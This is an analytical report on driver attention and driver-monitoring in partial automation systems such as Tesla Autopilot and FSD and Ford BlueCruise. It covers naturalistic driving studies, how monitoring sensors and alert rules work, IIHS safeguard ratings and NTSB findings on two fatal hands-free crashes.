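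A driver may see a warning and still not believe it. The DMV argued in its accusation that Tesla's disclaimer contradicted the original claims and so "does not cure the violation". A buyer who reads both "Full Self-Driving" and "not autonomous" has to decide which to take seriously. Electrek reports that Tesla's marketing suggested only "legal reasons" stood in the way of full autonomy. A buyer who believed that could regard the disclaimer as a formality.

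Warnings at the point of sale also miss people who drive the car but didn't buy it, such as the buyer's partner or friends. Buyers themselves may not all have seen the disclaimers on Tesla's website, since it is unclear whether they all saw the company's claims. In a lawsuit by Tesla customers, a federal court thought it reasonable to infer that almost everyone who spent thousands of dollars on the software had read Tesla's description of it online (Tushnet, 2025, *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*). An appeals court later undid the class action because there was no proof that the customers had all seen the same statement about the cars' hardware (Law360, *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*).

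Drivers also can't learn from a general disclaimer which situations the system handles badly. A driver can accept that the car is not autonomous and still assume that its cameras work in low sun. If Musk then writes that FSD works "in all conditions", his claim supports that assumption, which the disclaimer did not address.

Surveys show that owners can still misunderstand their systems after warnings and experience. In the IIHS study of cooperative steering, most drivers believed they could make small steering adjustments without their system switching off, whether or not that was true. Autopilot did not allow this when NHTSA tested it.

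In IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, around 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said their system had switched off during a drive and would not restart. Both systems do this when a driver ignores repeated warnings, though some users had confused it with a temporary suspension. IIHS concluded that many drivers had failed to respond to warnings. Some may have understood the warnings and ignored them anyway, and better wording would not change that.

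These surveys can't show whether disclaimers work, because they had no comparison group of owners who had never seen a warning. Without disclaimers, more owners might be mistaken. In Claims Journal's *Tesla's Autopilot Found Most Likely to Confuse Drivers on Safety* (2019), IIHS's president said of the 2018 survey that the message in Tesla's manual "clearly hasn't reached everybody", but most respondents had no reason to open the manual.

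Adding "(Supervised)" to the name solves part of the problem, because anyone who reads the full name also reads the correction. But drivers still can't tell from the name what to watch for, and Tesla's website put "Drives for You" directly after it.

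## What drivers do when the car is steering

Researchers have put cameras in people's cars to see what drivers actually do, because surveys record only what drivers believe and what they say they would do. Much of this work on Tesla drivers comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (2017) calls the method "naturalistic driving", in which people drive without a strict experimental design while equipment records video, sound and data from the car for days to years.

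A driver who stops supervising may have their eyes off the road, their hands off the wheel or their mind off the task. These often happen together, but not always. A driver can read a message with one hand on the wheel, watch the road carefully with both hands in their lap, or hold the wheel and look straight ahead while thinking about work.

Cameras can show where a driver's eyes and hands are, but researchers have to infer what the driver is thinking about or expects the car to do. They infer it from how the driver reacts when something goes wrong, which seldom happens on real roads.

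### The first moments on Autopilot

For *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, MIT researchers filmed 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways. They compared the periods around switching Autopilot on, around switching it off, and the steady driving in between. Immediately after Autopilot came on, glances down and at the centre screen rose above 18%, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%. The change came too quickly to be vigilance decline, so these owners seem to have relaxed because the car had taken over the steering.

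The MIT team also built a statistical model of where drivers look before and after they turn Autopilot off. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* uses data from 290 occasions when the driver took over and nothing urgent was happening. With Autopilot on, drivers looked away from the road more often and for longer.

Some headlines claimed that this research showed all Tesla drivers becoming inattentive. CleanTechnica's *MIT Study on Tesla Autopilot Users Highlights Eye Patterns* (2021) objected that looking away from the road does not necessarily mean a driver is distracted. The objection is fair for glances at the centre screen, which in a Model 3 displays the car's speed as well as the music, but less persuasive for downward glances, where there is little to see that helps with driving. None of the 290 takeovers was urgent, so the data show drivers'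 ordinary habits, not how well they would cope with an emergency.

### A month with the system

IIHS and MIT lent people cars for four weeks to see whether their habits changed with experience. In one trial, 29 drivers from the Boston area used a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. Volvo updated the software twice during the trial, so *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) splits the drivers into three groups by software version. Coders watched video of the drivers and noted when they handled a phone, used the car's controls, ate, groomed themselves or did similar things. The table covers highway driving above 25 miles per hour.

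| | Group A (10 drivers) | Group B (10 drivers) | Group C (9 drivers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distracted while driving manually, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% of the time | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| Distracted while driving manually, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Distracted with Pilot Assist on, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Distracted with Pilot Assist on, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| Hours with Pilot Assist on, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 7.9 |

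Groups A and B were at first more careful with Pilot Assist than without it, but their distraction more than tripled in the second two weeks. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start.

Group B's 24.7% comes from about 36 minutes of driving (bottom row), and nearly all the distraction was eating, grooming and similar activities, so a few long episodes could account for it. Group C's figures rest on far more driving, but that group also had the newest software, and its training had stressed the system's benefits, whereas the other groups' training had stressed its limits. Reagan said in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that the researchers could not be sure the software changes explained the differences.

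Drivers also chose when to switch Pilot Assist on. A driver who turns it on to eat a sandwich will appear in the data as distracted during automation, even though they might have eaten it anyway.

After correcting errors in the video coding, IIHS reported in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) that the ten drivers in group A were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month with Pilot Assist as at the beginning. In the 2024 paper, however, the odds of having both hands off are 17 times as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving during the second fortnight, and the increase over time is between nine- and tenfold. With so few drivers, the true value of the seventeenfold figure could plausibly be anywhere between three and 88. Even in that fortnight, group A had both hands off the wheel for only 6.2% of the time with Pilot Assist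 on, and group B almost never let go.

### Learning the rhythm of the reminders

In the other four-week trial, reported in *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people driving a 2020 Tesla Model 3. Twelve were men, and none of the 14 had used partial automation before. They drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on.

At that time Autopilot monitored the driver's attention by checking for a slight turning force on the wheel. If it detected none, it displayed a silent message on the centre screen with a flashing blue light. If the driver still did nothing, the car beeped, then sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

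The cars issued 3,858 reminders, 98% of which stopped at the silent message. Between the first and fourth weeks, the estimated rate of these silent reminders rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, or about one every three miles, while the rate of reminders that escalated fell from 4.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 miles.

In the stretches of driving around silent reminders, the share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first. Time spent looking off the road, not counting looks at the screen, rose by nine points, and so did time spent on activities unrelated to driving. Drivers who let go of the wheel after a reminder did so about a second sooner than they had at the start. IIHS president David Harkey blamed what drivers learn from the reminders, saying in a news release that people trained to think paying attention means nudging the wheel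 will do exactly that.

Some drivers didn't even use their hands. In 126 cases they moved the wheel with another part of the body, such as a knee.

The reminders also drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Drivers were looking at the road 77% of the time just before a silent reminder, 56% during it and 74% afterwards. They spent most of the lost time looking at the screen where the message appeared. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) similarly found that when a hands-free system switched itself off, drivers took shorter looks at the road and kept moving their eyes between the road and the instrument display.

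A hand resting lightly on the wheel may not turn it enough to register, so a higher rate of reminders doesn't necessarily mean drivers are supervising the car less. Just over half of the silent reminders appeared when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. That share fell from 80% in the first week to 43% in the fourth, by which time most reminders went to drivers who had let go.

Four of the 14 drivers ignored the warnings long enough to be locked out of Autopilot, for a total of 16 lockouts. Three of the four tried to turn it back on during the same trip, two of them within two seconds of a lockout. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth. Mueller and colleagues conclude that lockouts deter prolonged misuse, but one driver accounted for 12 of the 16, so the evidence is mainly about that person.

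The researchers examined only the driving around reminders, not whole trips. A driver who nudged the wheel on schedule while reading a phone could avoid all reminders and so would not appear in the analysis. The participants were also getting used to an unfamiliar car, and a month may be too short for their habits to settle.

### Evidence that Autopilot drivers stay alert

In 2019, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, by Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT, reached a much more reassuring conclusion. The researchers examined 18,928 occasions when Autopilot was switched off and identified 8,729 "tricky situations", moments when the driver might need to act. They judged from the video whether the driver had responded in time.

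Fridman's team judged that drivers had shown "functional vigilance" in every case, meaning that they noticed what mattered and chose sensibly when to drive and when to supervise, even if they did not watch the road constantly. According to *MIT Study*, a summary by Rei on the technology forum Slashdot, drivers acted before the problem developed in 90.6% of the situations and responded promptly once it had in 4.5%. The rest fell into neither category, but none were slow responses or misses.

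This is strong evidence against the idea that automation makes everyone stop paying attention. The drivers covered about 112,500 miles on Autopilot, more than nine times as many as in the IIHS trial. Looking away from the road is also not dangerous in itself. A driver who glances at a screen on a clear, straight highway and looks up well before an interchange may be supervising the car well.

However, the researchers drew their sample from occasions when Autopilot was switched off. If a driver failed to notice a problem but came to no harm because the car handled it or another motorist swerved, Autopilot stayed on and the incident was not included. The method could therefore detect when drivers took over late, but not when they should have taken over and never did.

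The sample was also too small to include many rare failures. Its drivers met a tricky situation about every 13 miles, but if critical failures happened once in 50,000 miles, the hypothetical figure used earlier, its 112,500 miles would contain only about two. Drivers who handle common problems such as faded lane markings well could still miss a stopped lorry of the kind they meet once in several years.

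Edward Niedermeyer, a persistent critic of Tesla's safety claims, raised further objections in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*. The data contained no crashes. MIT had screened drivers who borrowed its cars, checking for criminal records and poor driving, and had trained them more thoroughly than Tesla trains buyers. The owners who drove their own cars had volunteered, some through Tesla fan forums, and might have wanted to make Autopilot look good.

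All the participants knew they were on camera. One wrote in the Slashdot discussion that he had answered a flyer at a Tesla service centre. He said he remembered the cameras and paid extra attention perhaps 1% of the time. That is one man's estimate, but it suggests that being filmed may matter less than who volunteers.

Fridman's team acknowledged several of these limits. One explanation they offered for the result is that tricky situations may have been common enough to stop drivers from trusting Autopilot too much. Most of the cars had Tesla's first generation of Autopilot hardware, which made many mistakes that drivers could learn from, so the result may not apply to newer cars.

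A more recent collection, not limited to Teslas, has the same shortcoming. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in cars of 23 makes. The recordings came from openpilot, driver-assistance software that can either drive the car or just log what the factory system does. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, excluding planned manoeuvres such as turns, the driver had begun to act before the system switched off.

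This supports the idea that drivers often step in on their own initiative. But drivers often switch a system off by pressing the brake, so the order of events doesn't show how early they noticed the problem. The danger sometimes continued after the driver took control. In 78.5% of the 2,031 takeovers where the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before it. The cameras faced the road, so the recordings don't show where the drivers had been looking.

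### Eyes on the obstacle, hands on the wheel

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, staged failures on a test track to see how drivers respond when they don't expect one. They ran three experiments with 106 drivers. The car drove itself reliably behind another vehicle for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle in front pulled out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automation would not avoid.

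Reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, as intended. Yet 21 of the 76 drivers in the main result (28%) hit the object while looking straight at it. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibilities did not prevent these collisions either.

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to drivers' mistaken expectations of the car. These drivers saw the obstacle but did not understand that they had to act. The car had driven faultlessly for half an hour, and they apparently expected it to brake or steer around the obstacle.

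The 28% figure comes from a test track and is not an estimate for public roads. People on a test track may assume that the experimenters won't let them come to harm, which makes it easier to wait and see. Most of the drivers avoided the object, but the experiment shows that a driver can be looking ahead and holding the wheel and still not be ready to act.

Steering may itself help keep a driver ready. When people steer, what they see continually guides their hands. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* explains that this link breaks down when the car takes over the steering. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which drivers who didn't have to steer looked further ahead, but drove less steadily once they took back control.

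A wandering mind is hard to detect because it may leave no outward sign until the driver has to act. Mueller and colleagues note that no technology on the market can determine what a driver is thinking. In *80 MPH and out-of-the-loop*, Biondi, Lohani and colleagues used physiological measurements to study arousal in people driving a Model S with Autopilot. Such measurements could help identify drowsy drivers, but an alert driver may still be wrong about what the car will do.

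A driver's failure to react does not necessarily show trust in the automation. In *Do you trust me?*, a person hidden in the back seat simulated the automation, and most participants did not intervene when the car swerved around a hazard that suddenly came into view. The researchers concluded that participants trusted the system after just a couple of hours. But they had not asked about trust, and drivers may also do nothing because they are startled or see that the car is already avoiding the hazard.

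### What Tesla drivers say, and what is known about FSD

Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed 103 users of Autopilot and FSD Beta, the largest set of interviews with Tesla drivers described here. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) reports that the interviewees said the hands-on-wheel check was easy to get around or misunderstand. Some knowingly broke the rules, and others used the system in unsafe places because they were inexperienced or did not know its limits.

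Drivers also expressed plenty of distrust in the interviews. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one driver reports not using the system for about a month after the car suddenly braked from 80 to about 40 miles per hour on an interstate in perfect weather. Others complained of getting reminders to hold the wheel when they were already holding it. Such false alarms may lead drivers to treat reminders as a nuisance to silence.

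Mukherjee and colleagues interviewed 17 FSD users between March and July 2024, around the time Tesla replaced "Beta" with "(Supervised)" in the product's name. Fifteen reported using FSD at least 90% of the time. One said he had fallen asleep on the highway and "almost missed a few seconds". Another said that on long drives "you could zone out" and not remember that you were driving.

The driver who described zoning out also said that an unexpected manoeuvre made them more alert. A third interviewee had to rebuild trust after each software update by relearning what the car could and couldn't do. A fourth, who had driven through the same intersections about a hundred times, said that FSD behaved the same way 98 times, then did something different "out of the blue". These accounts fit the laboratory finding that people check more when a system's reliability varies, but the drivers were describing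 their attention from memory and couldn't report lapses they never noticed.

There is little evidence about drivers using current versions of FSD. The 17 interviewees came mostly from social media and personal referrals, so their accounts can't establish how common sleeping or zoning out is, and Tesla has changed the software many times since 2024. The IIHS trial of Autopilot used software from 2021 and 2022, and the other filmed studies of Tesla drivers are about as old or older. No filmed study of comparable detail appears to cover people using FSD (Supervised).

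The older results may not fully apply today. Nudging the wheel when prompted matters less in a car that checks attention mainly with a cabin camera, and city streets give drivers more to watch than highways do. But the 2019 drivers met a tricky situation about every 13 miles, which helped keep them alert, and an FSD driver may now go much further without one.

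## How the car checks that the driver is paying attention

A Level 2 system depends on a driver who is watching the road, but no sensor measures attention itself. Carmakers measure things that usually go with attention, such as a hand on the wheel or eyes turned towards the windscreen. Software checks these measurements against a rule, often a time limit, and warns the driver who breaks it. Even with a perfect sensor, an inattentive driver may get no warning, because the rule may be too lax or the driver may be thinking about something else.

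### Hands on the wheel

For years Tesla checked that drivers were paying attention by measuring torque, or twisting force, on the steering wheel. Power steering already needs a sensor for this, so the check requires no extra hardware. Cristovao wrote in *Tesla adds Driver Monitoring System, DMS to Model 3 and Model Y* (2021) that the checks came about every 30 to 60 seconds, though Tesla had changed the interval several times.

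A torque sensor detects turning rather than touch, so drivers who are holding the wheel can still get reminders. Some other carmakers avoid this problem by using capacitive sensing. Electrodes under the surface of the rim create a weak electric field that changes when a hand comes close, so the car can detect even a light grip.

Neither sensor tracks the driver's eyes, and drivers can satisfy some hands-on checks without paying attention. NHTSA found that drivers had crashed on Autopilot while meeting Tesla's monitoring criteria, before the 2023 recall tightened them. The agency called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak monitoring with a system that drivers could use so freely. Hilotin's *Tesla recalls 2.74 million China-built Model 3 and Y EVs* reports that China's market regulator also concluded that torque cannot reliably show whether a driver is looking at the road. Tesla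 recalled those cars in August 2026 to add camera monitoring.

Checking hand position is still useful because a driver who is holding the wheel can steer sooner in an emergency. The IIHS test protocol therefore calls for the driver's eyes to be on the road and their hands to be on the wheel or ready to grab it.

### From a picture of a face to a warning

A camera facing the driver provides more direct evidence of attention. In each image, software finds the face and locates landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose. It uses their arrangement to calculate head pose, which is how the head is turned and tilted. The position of the pupils shows where the eyes point relative to the head. The software combines the two to calculate the driver's gaze, a line from the eyes into the cabin or through the windscreen. Head pose alone is not enough, because a driver can face forwards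 and look down at their lap by moving only their eyes.

The software detects drowsiness by measuring the gap between the eyelids. A common measure, PERCLOS, is the proportion of time, over about a minute, that the lids cover at least 80% of the pupils. Tesla has a separate drowsiness warning for some markets, and Electrek reported that the company planned to count yawns and blinks.

The software then uses the driver's gaze to determine whether they are paying attention. One example is Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving on certain mapped highways. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes the version in a 2022 Mustang Mach-E, which has a camera on the steering column. Ford divided the driver's surroundings into zones, including the windscreen, side windows, instrument panel, central screen and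 footwells. The software classifies the driver as attentive only when their gaze falls on the windscreen.

If the driver looks away from the windscreen for five seconds straight, the car displays a warning, usually with a chime. If the driver still doesn't look back, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally brakes to about 6 miles per hour or a stop. But a 0.2-second look at the windscreen normally resets the five-second timer.

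At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 156 metres in five seconds. Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars for safety, has stricter rules for cars seeking its top rating. The car must warn a driver who looks away for more than three seconds, or whose shorter glances away add up to ten seconds within any 30. The ten-second count resets only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds.

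These rules work only if the software has a usable picture. An ordinary camera may not capture the eyes in the dark, so many systems light the face with infrared, which people cannot see. Sunglasses can block infrared as well as visible light, leaving the software with little except head pose. A hat brim or a raised hand can hide the face.

A camera on the steering column has a good view of the driver's face but a poor view of the hands. Tesla mounts its camera above the rear-view mirror and uses it to check the driver's hands and arms as well. The older torque check remains as a backup. When the camera lacks a clear view of the hands and arms, according to Tesla's manual, the car periodically asks the driver to apply a slight turning force to the wheel.

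### Why an accurate detector still gives false alarms

Engineers describe the accuracy of a driver-monitoring detector by its sensitivity, the share of inattentive moments it flags, and its specificity, the share of attentive moments it does not flag. If a driver is inattentive 5% of the time, a detector that scores 95% on both measures will still give as many false alarms as correct ones.

Suppose a driver is inattentive 5% of the time, and the detector correctly flags 95% of inattentive moments but wrongly flags 5% of attentive ones. If the car makes 1,000 checks, the driver is inattentive in 50 of them, and the detector flags 47.5 of those on average. It also wrongly flags 47.5 of the 950 checks in which the driver is attentive. Half of the flags are therefore false, because there are 19 times as many attentive checks as inattentive ones.

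In general, if p is the share of time the driver is inattentive, the share of alarms that are false is:

(1 − p)(1 − specificity) / [(1 − p)(1 − specificity) + p × sensitivity]

The table shows how the result changes with each figure.

| Time inattentive | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| 5% | 99% | 95% | 49% |
| 5% | 95% | 99% | 17% |
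| 1% | 95% | 95% | 84% |
| 30% | 95% | 95% | 11% |

Raising the monitoring system's sensitivity hardly reduces the share of alarms that are false, because false alarms all occur when the driver is attentive. Raising its specificity from 95% to 99% cuts false alarms by four-fifths. The most attentive drivers have the least reason to believe the alarms. At 95% specificity, about five in six alarms are wrong for a driver who is inattentive only 1% of the time.

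A car could reduce false alarms by warning the driver only after two bad readings in a row. If errors in separate checks were independent, it would wrongly flag 0.25% of attentive moments and still catch about 90% of inattentive ones. About 5% of its alarms would be false.

The software's errors are rarely independent. If sunglasses cause one misreading, they will probably cause another a fifth of a second later. Delaying the warning also lets an inattentive driver travel further before being alerted. Even perfect gaze tracking would not eliminate false alarms, because good driving sometimes requires looking away from the windscreen, for example to glance over the shoulder before changing lanes. Shortening the time limit will catch more distracted drivers, but it will also annoy more drivers who are paying attention.

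### How Tesla's checks and penalties have changed

Release notes in Not Tesla App's *Full Self-Driving (Beta) Suspension* show that Tesla started using the cabin camera to monitor drivers in 2021, but steering-wheel torque remained the main check until 2024. The software then began relying mainly on the camera while FSD was on, according to Not Tesla App's *FSD (Supervised) v12.4.2*. Drivers who kept their eyes on the road got far fewer reminders to touch the wheel, Notebookcheck reported, though the car went back to checking torque if they wore sunglasses or a low-brimmed hat, or if the cabin was too dark.

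The camera can catch a driver who is holding the wheel but looking at their lap, which the torque sensor could not. But an attentive driver no longer had to touch the wheel regularly, so their hands could be further from it when something went wrong.

Tesla now keeps the camera check active when the driver wears sunglasses, and its manual says the camera does not need a full view of the eyes. The manual gives no figures for how often the software misjudges whether drivers in sunglasses are paying attention.

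Tesla also penalises drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings. Early in the FSD Beta, a driver with three strikes could not use FSD on city streets until Tesla chose to reset the count, which Not a Tesla App described as frustrating for testers. From December 2022, five strikes led to a two-week suspension, according to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Beta Strikeouts Now Last 2 Weeks* (2023).

The current rules are milder. The May 2026 edition of the manual describes the following sequence:

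1. If the driver repeatedly looks away, the car displays a warning, which disappears once they look back at the road.
2. If the driver keeps ignoring warnings, they escalate, and the car then disables FSD for the rest of the drive. Tesla calls this a "strikeout".
3. If the driver still does not take the wheel, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop.
4. After five strikeouts, Tesla suspends FSD and Autosteer for a week. The driver can still use Traffic-Aware Cruise Control.

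Tesla removes a strike from a driver's record after three and a half days without another. Until May 2024, drivers generally had to wait for a major software update to clear their record. Tesla then began removing one strike a week, and in September 2025 it halved the wait, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Lowers Autopilot and FSD Strike Forgiveness Window to 3.5 Days* (2025). The September update also made the monitoring less aggressive.

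Under the current rule, a driver could have a strikeout every four days, or about 90 a year, without ever being suspended. Under the weekly rule, a driver could have had one every eight days, or about 45 a year. Few drivers would come close to either figure, because a strikeout requires ignoring several warnings in a row. For the same reason, suspensions do little about a driver who responds to every warning and then looks away again.

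Tesla also changed the monitoring software in 2026, but it is harder to tell whether the changes made monitoring stricter or looser. Teslarati, a news site that covers the company, reported that Tesla had apparently scaled monitoring back in several releases before promising better sensitivity in an update on 3 June. The newsletter Tesletter reported in *Issue 412* that the updated software tracked eyes better through glasses and in difficult light. But its strictness depended on the "speed profile", which sets how fast and assertively FSD drives. In informal tests, warnings came quickly in the most assertive profile and much more slowly in a calmer one, even when the driver was using a phone.

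This makes some sense, since a distracted driver has less time to recover at higher speed. But Tesla's manual forbids drivers to use handheld devices in any profile, and a gentle setting does little to protect a pedestrian on a quiet street.

An NBC News investigation found 43 videos of Tesla owners who were asleep or otherwise distracted, including 17 posted in 2026 (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). One owner told NBC that he sleeps while the system is on, saying, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away."

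The videos suggest that the monitoring does not reliably stop drivers from sleeping. They can't show how common this is, because people post unusual behaviour and nobody knows how many other drivers the car woke or locked out. *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), from Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi's office, cites the investigation in calling for federal action. In his letter, he asked whether the camera still works when a driver wears sunglasses or something covers the lens.

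Krishnamoorthi also objected to a message that encouraged drivers to "stay focused with FSD" when the car had detected that they were drowsy. NHTSA has raised the same concern, telling Tesla that promoting FSD to drowsy drivers contradicts the company's own manuals. A drowsy driver may well be safer with the car steering until it makes a mistake, which the driver may then be too drowsy to correct. Advice to stop and rest would address the drowsiness itself.

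### How other makers compare

In March 2024, IIHS published its first ratings of how well the safeguards in 14 partial automation systems discourage misuse. The ratings do not cover how well the systems drive. To earn a "good" rating, a system must monitor both the driver's gaze and hands, give visible and audible warnings, and stop the car if the driver does not respond.

The other requirements concern the automation itself. The driver must start or confirm each lane change and be able to steer without the system resisting. Cruise control must not resume by itself after a long stop or while the driver is looking away. The automation must not work above 80 miles per hour, or when automatic emergency braking or lane-departure protection is switched off.

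No system earned a good rating overall. One was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor. The table shows some of the results.

| System | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Emergency procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | Acceptable |
| General Motors Super Cruise | Marginal | Poor | Good | Good |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | Marginal | Marginal | Acceptable | Marginal |
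| Ford BlueCruise | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Marginal |
| Mercedes-Benz Active Distance Assist | Poor | Marginal | Poor | Acceptable |
| Tesla Autopilot | Poor | Poor | Poor | Acceptable |
| Tesla FSD Beta | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable |

Eight of the 14 systems were rated poor at driver monitoring, including ones from Tesla, General Motors, Volvo and Genesis. In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work*, David Harkey said that fixes were readily available because at least one system had performed well in each category. That was a generous description of driver monitoring, where the best systems, Ford's two, were rated only acceptable.

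The ratings are also a poor guide to today's Teslas because IIHS tested software from 2023, before the recall and before Tesla made the camera its main check. Teslas might score better on monitoring in a new test, but FSD would probably still fall short overall because it changes lanes without the driver's confirmation and can be switched on at speeds up to 85 miles per hour.

IIHS scored the systems on their features, not on how often people using each one crashed, so the ratings do not show that better safeguards prevent crashes.

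### Two fatal crashes with a working camera

In early 2024, within eight days of each other, two Ford Mach-Es with BlueCruise in hands-free mode hit stationary cars on highways at night, killing three people. Both were 2022 models, the type of car whose driver monitoring IIHS rated joint best. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before the impact, but the cameras were working and recorded useful data about each driver in the last few seconds before it.

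On 24 February in San Antonio, Texas, a man was following navigation directions to a charging station at about 75 miles per hour. A Honda had stopped in his lane, possibly because its driver was impaired by alcohol. In the last five seconds, according to the NTSB, the Ford driver looked back and forth between the central screen and the road:

| Where he looked | For how long |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 seconds |
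| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.0 second |
| Road | 0.2 seconds |

The driver spent four of those five seconds looking at the screen, while the car covered about 167 metres. The monitoring software classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. He never looked away for a full five seconds in that period, and each look at the road reset the timer.

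The camera tracked his gaze correctly. The problem was Ford's rule, which applied to each look away separately. A three-second limit would not have helped in the final moments either, because his longest look at the screen lasted 1.6 seconds.

A rule that added up the time the driver spent looking away might have worked better. Euro NCAP allows a total of ten seconds, and the driver must look at the road for two seconds to reset the count. The NTSB estimated that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash, and none of his looks at the road in the last five seconds came close to two seconds. A car following Euro NCAP's rule should have kept warning him, although he had already gone back to the screen after two warnings, given 29 and eight seconds before the crash.

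The second crash, on 3 March in Philadelphia, exposed a different weakness. A woman driving a Ford at about 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit hit a stopped Hyundai and pushed it into a Toyota. The drivers of both stopped cars died. The NTSB blamed the crash on her impairment from alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and her distraction, probably by a mobile phone. It also cited her over-reliance on BlueCruise.

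In the five seconds before a crash involving a Ford, the car's monitoring software reported with high confidence that the driver was looking at the road. An image taken two seconds before the crash showed her facing forwards with her eyes open and an object in her hand. Investigators tested a similar car with another driver and found that the software could not distinguish between looking at the road and looking at a phone in the same line of sight. A stricter limit on how long drivers may look away would have made no difference, because the software had not detected her looking away. Ford had also not designed the camera system to detect drowsiness or impairment.

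Both drivers had to notice a hazard that their cars were unlikely to avoid on their own. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles above 65 mph, because the sensors might mistake a sign or bridge for a car and make the car brake unnecessarily. The owner's manual did not mention this restriction. Emergency braking was on in both cars, but Ford told investigators it would not expect current systems to respond reliably in such conditions. The design reduced false braking but left the driver with more to watch for, and the system Ford relied on to monitor the driver also had to limit false alarms.

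In a CNN report carried by KTVZ, Ford said the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, which was mainly about how Ford had designed the system. Ford had updated BlueCruise by March 2026, but NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the crashes would still have happened with the newer version, Shepardson reported for Reuters.

Two fatal crashes cannot show how often camera monitoring works, because the NTSB does not usually investigate cases where a driver looks up after a warning and brakes in time. The NTSB regards Ford's combination of gaze and torque monitoring as an improvement on torque alone. It wants carmakers' systems to add up short glances away from the road, detect whether the driver is looking at the road or at an object in front of it, and issue warnings sooner.

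These changes would address the weaknesses in both crashes, but they would not catch every driver who fails to react. In the test-track experiment, some drivers hit an obstacle while looking straight at it, and even a perfect gaze tracker would have classified them as attentive.

The NTSB therefore considers it better to design systems that keep drivers involved than to rely on monitoring and warnings. One option is the cooperative steering described earlier. BlueCruise already allowed drivers to make small steering corrections, but in hands-free mode they did not need to, and neither driver was steering before the crash.

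## Warnings, handovers and confusion about who is steering

When a partial automation system encounters something it cannot handle, the driver has to take over. Ideally, the software detects the problem and warns the driver, who looks up, works out what is wrong, and brakes or steers. The car keeps moving throughout. The software may fail to detect the problem, in which case the driver gets no warning.

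### The steps of a handover

NHTSA broke down the car's part of a handover in its July 2026 letter to Tesla about crashes in poor visibility. It asked how long FSD takes over each of these steps when fog, dust or glare comes into view:

1. The software recognises that the conditions may impair the cameras.
2. It decides whether to keep driving or to hand control to the driver.
3. It alerts the driver.
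4. It switches itself off.

NHTSA also asked whether the car brakes, slows or steers before FSD switches off, and which conditions FSD cannot recognise.

The driver then has to notice the alert, look at the road, find the hazard, realize that the car will not deal with it, and steer or brake. The test-track drivers who hit an obstacle in plain view showed that looking at the road is not enough.

When a driver stops paying attention, Autopilot, FSD and Ford's BlueCruise all respond in roughly the same order, first with a silent message, then with a sound, and finally by slowing the car. Starting with a silent message makes sense because it barely disturbs a driver who was watching the road all along. A sound can reach someone who is looking at a phone and would miss the message. Slowing the car comes last because it can surprise the traffic behind, but it works even if the driver is asleep.

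This gradual approach suits a driver whose attention has wandered on a clear road, where a few more seconds may do no harm, but it is too slow when a hazard is already close. Software that is becoming unable to detect the road therefore has to warn the driver very early or start with a warning that nobody could miss.

### How long drivers take

Researchers measure "takeover time" from the moment a car signals the driver to take over, or fails, until the driver first acts. Many of their experiments simulate Level 3 cars, whose drivers may stop watching the road until the car signals them to take over.

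In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people to take back control of a simulated car on a motorway when nothing urgent was happening. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The researchers argued that designers should plan for this whole range, because a handover timed for the average driver is too short for many drivers.

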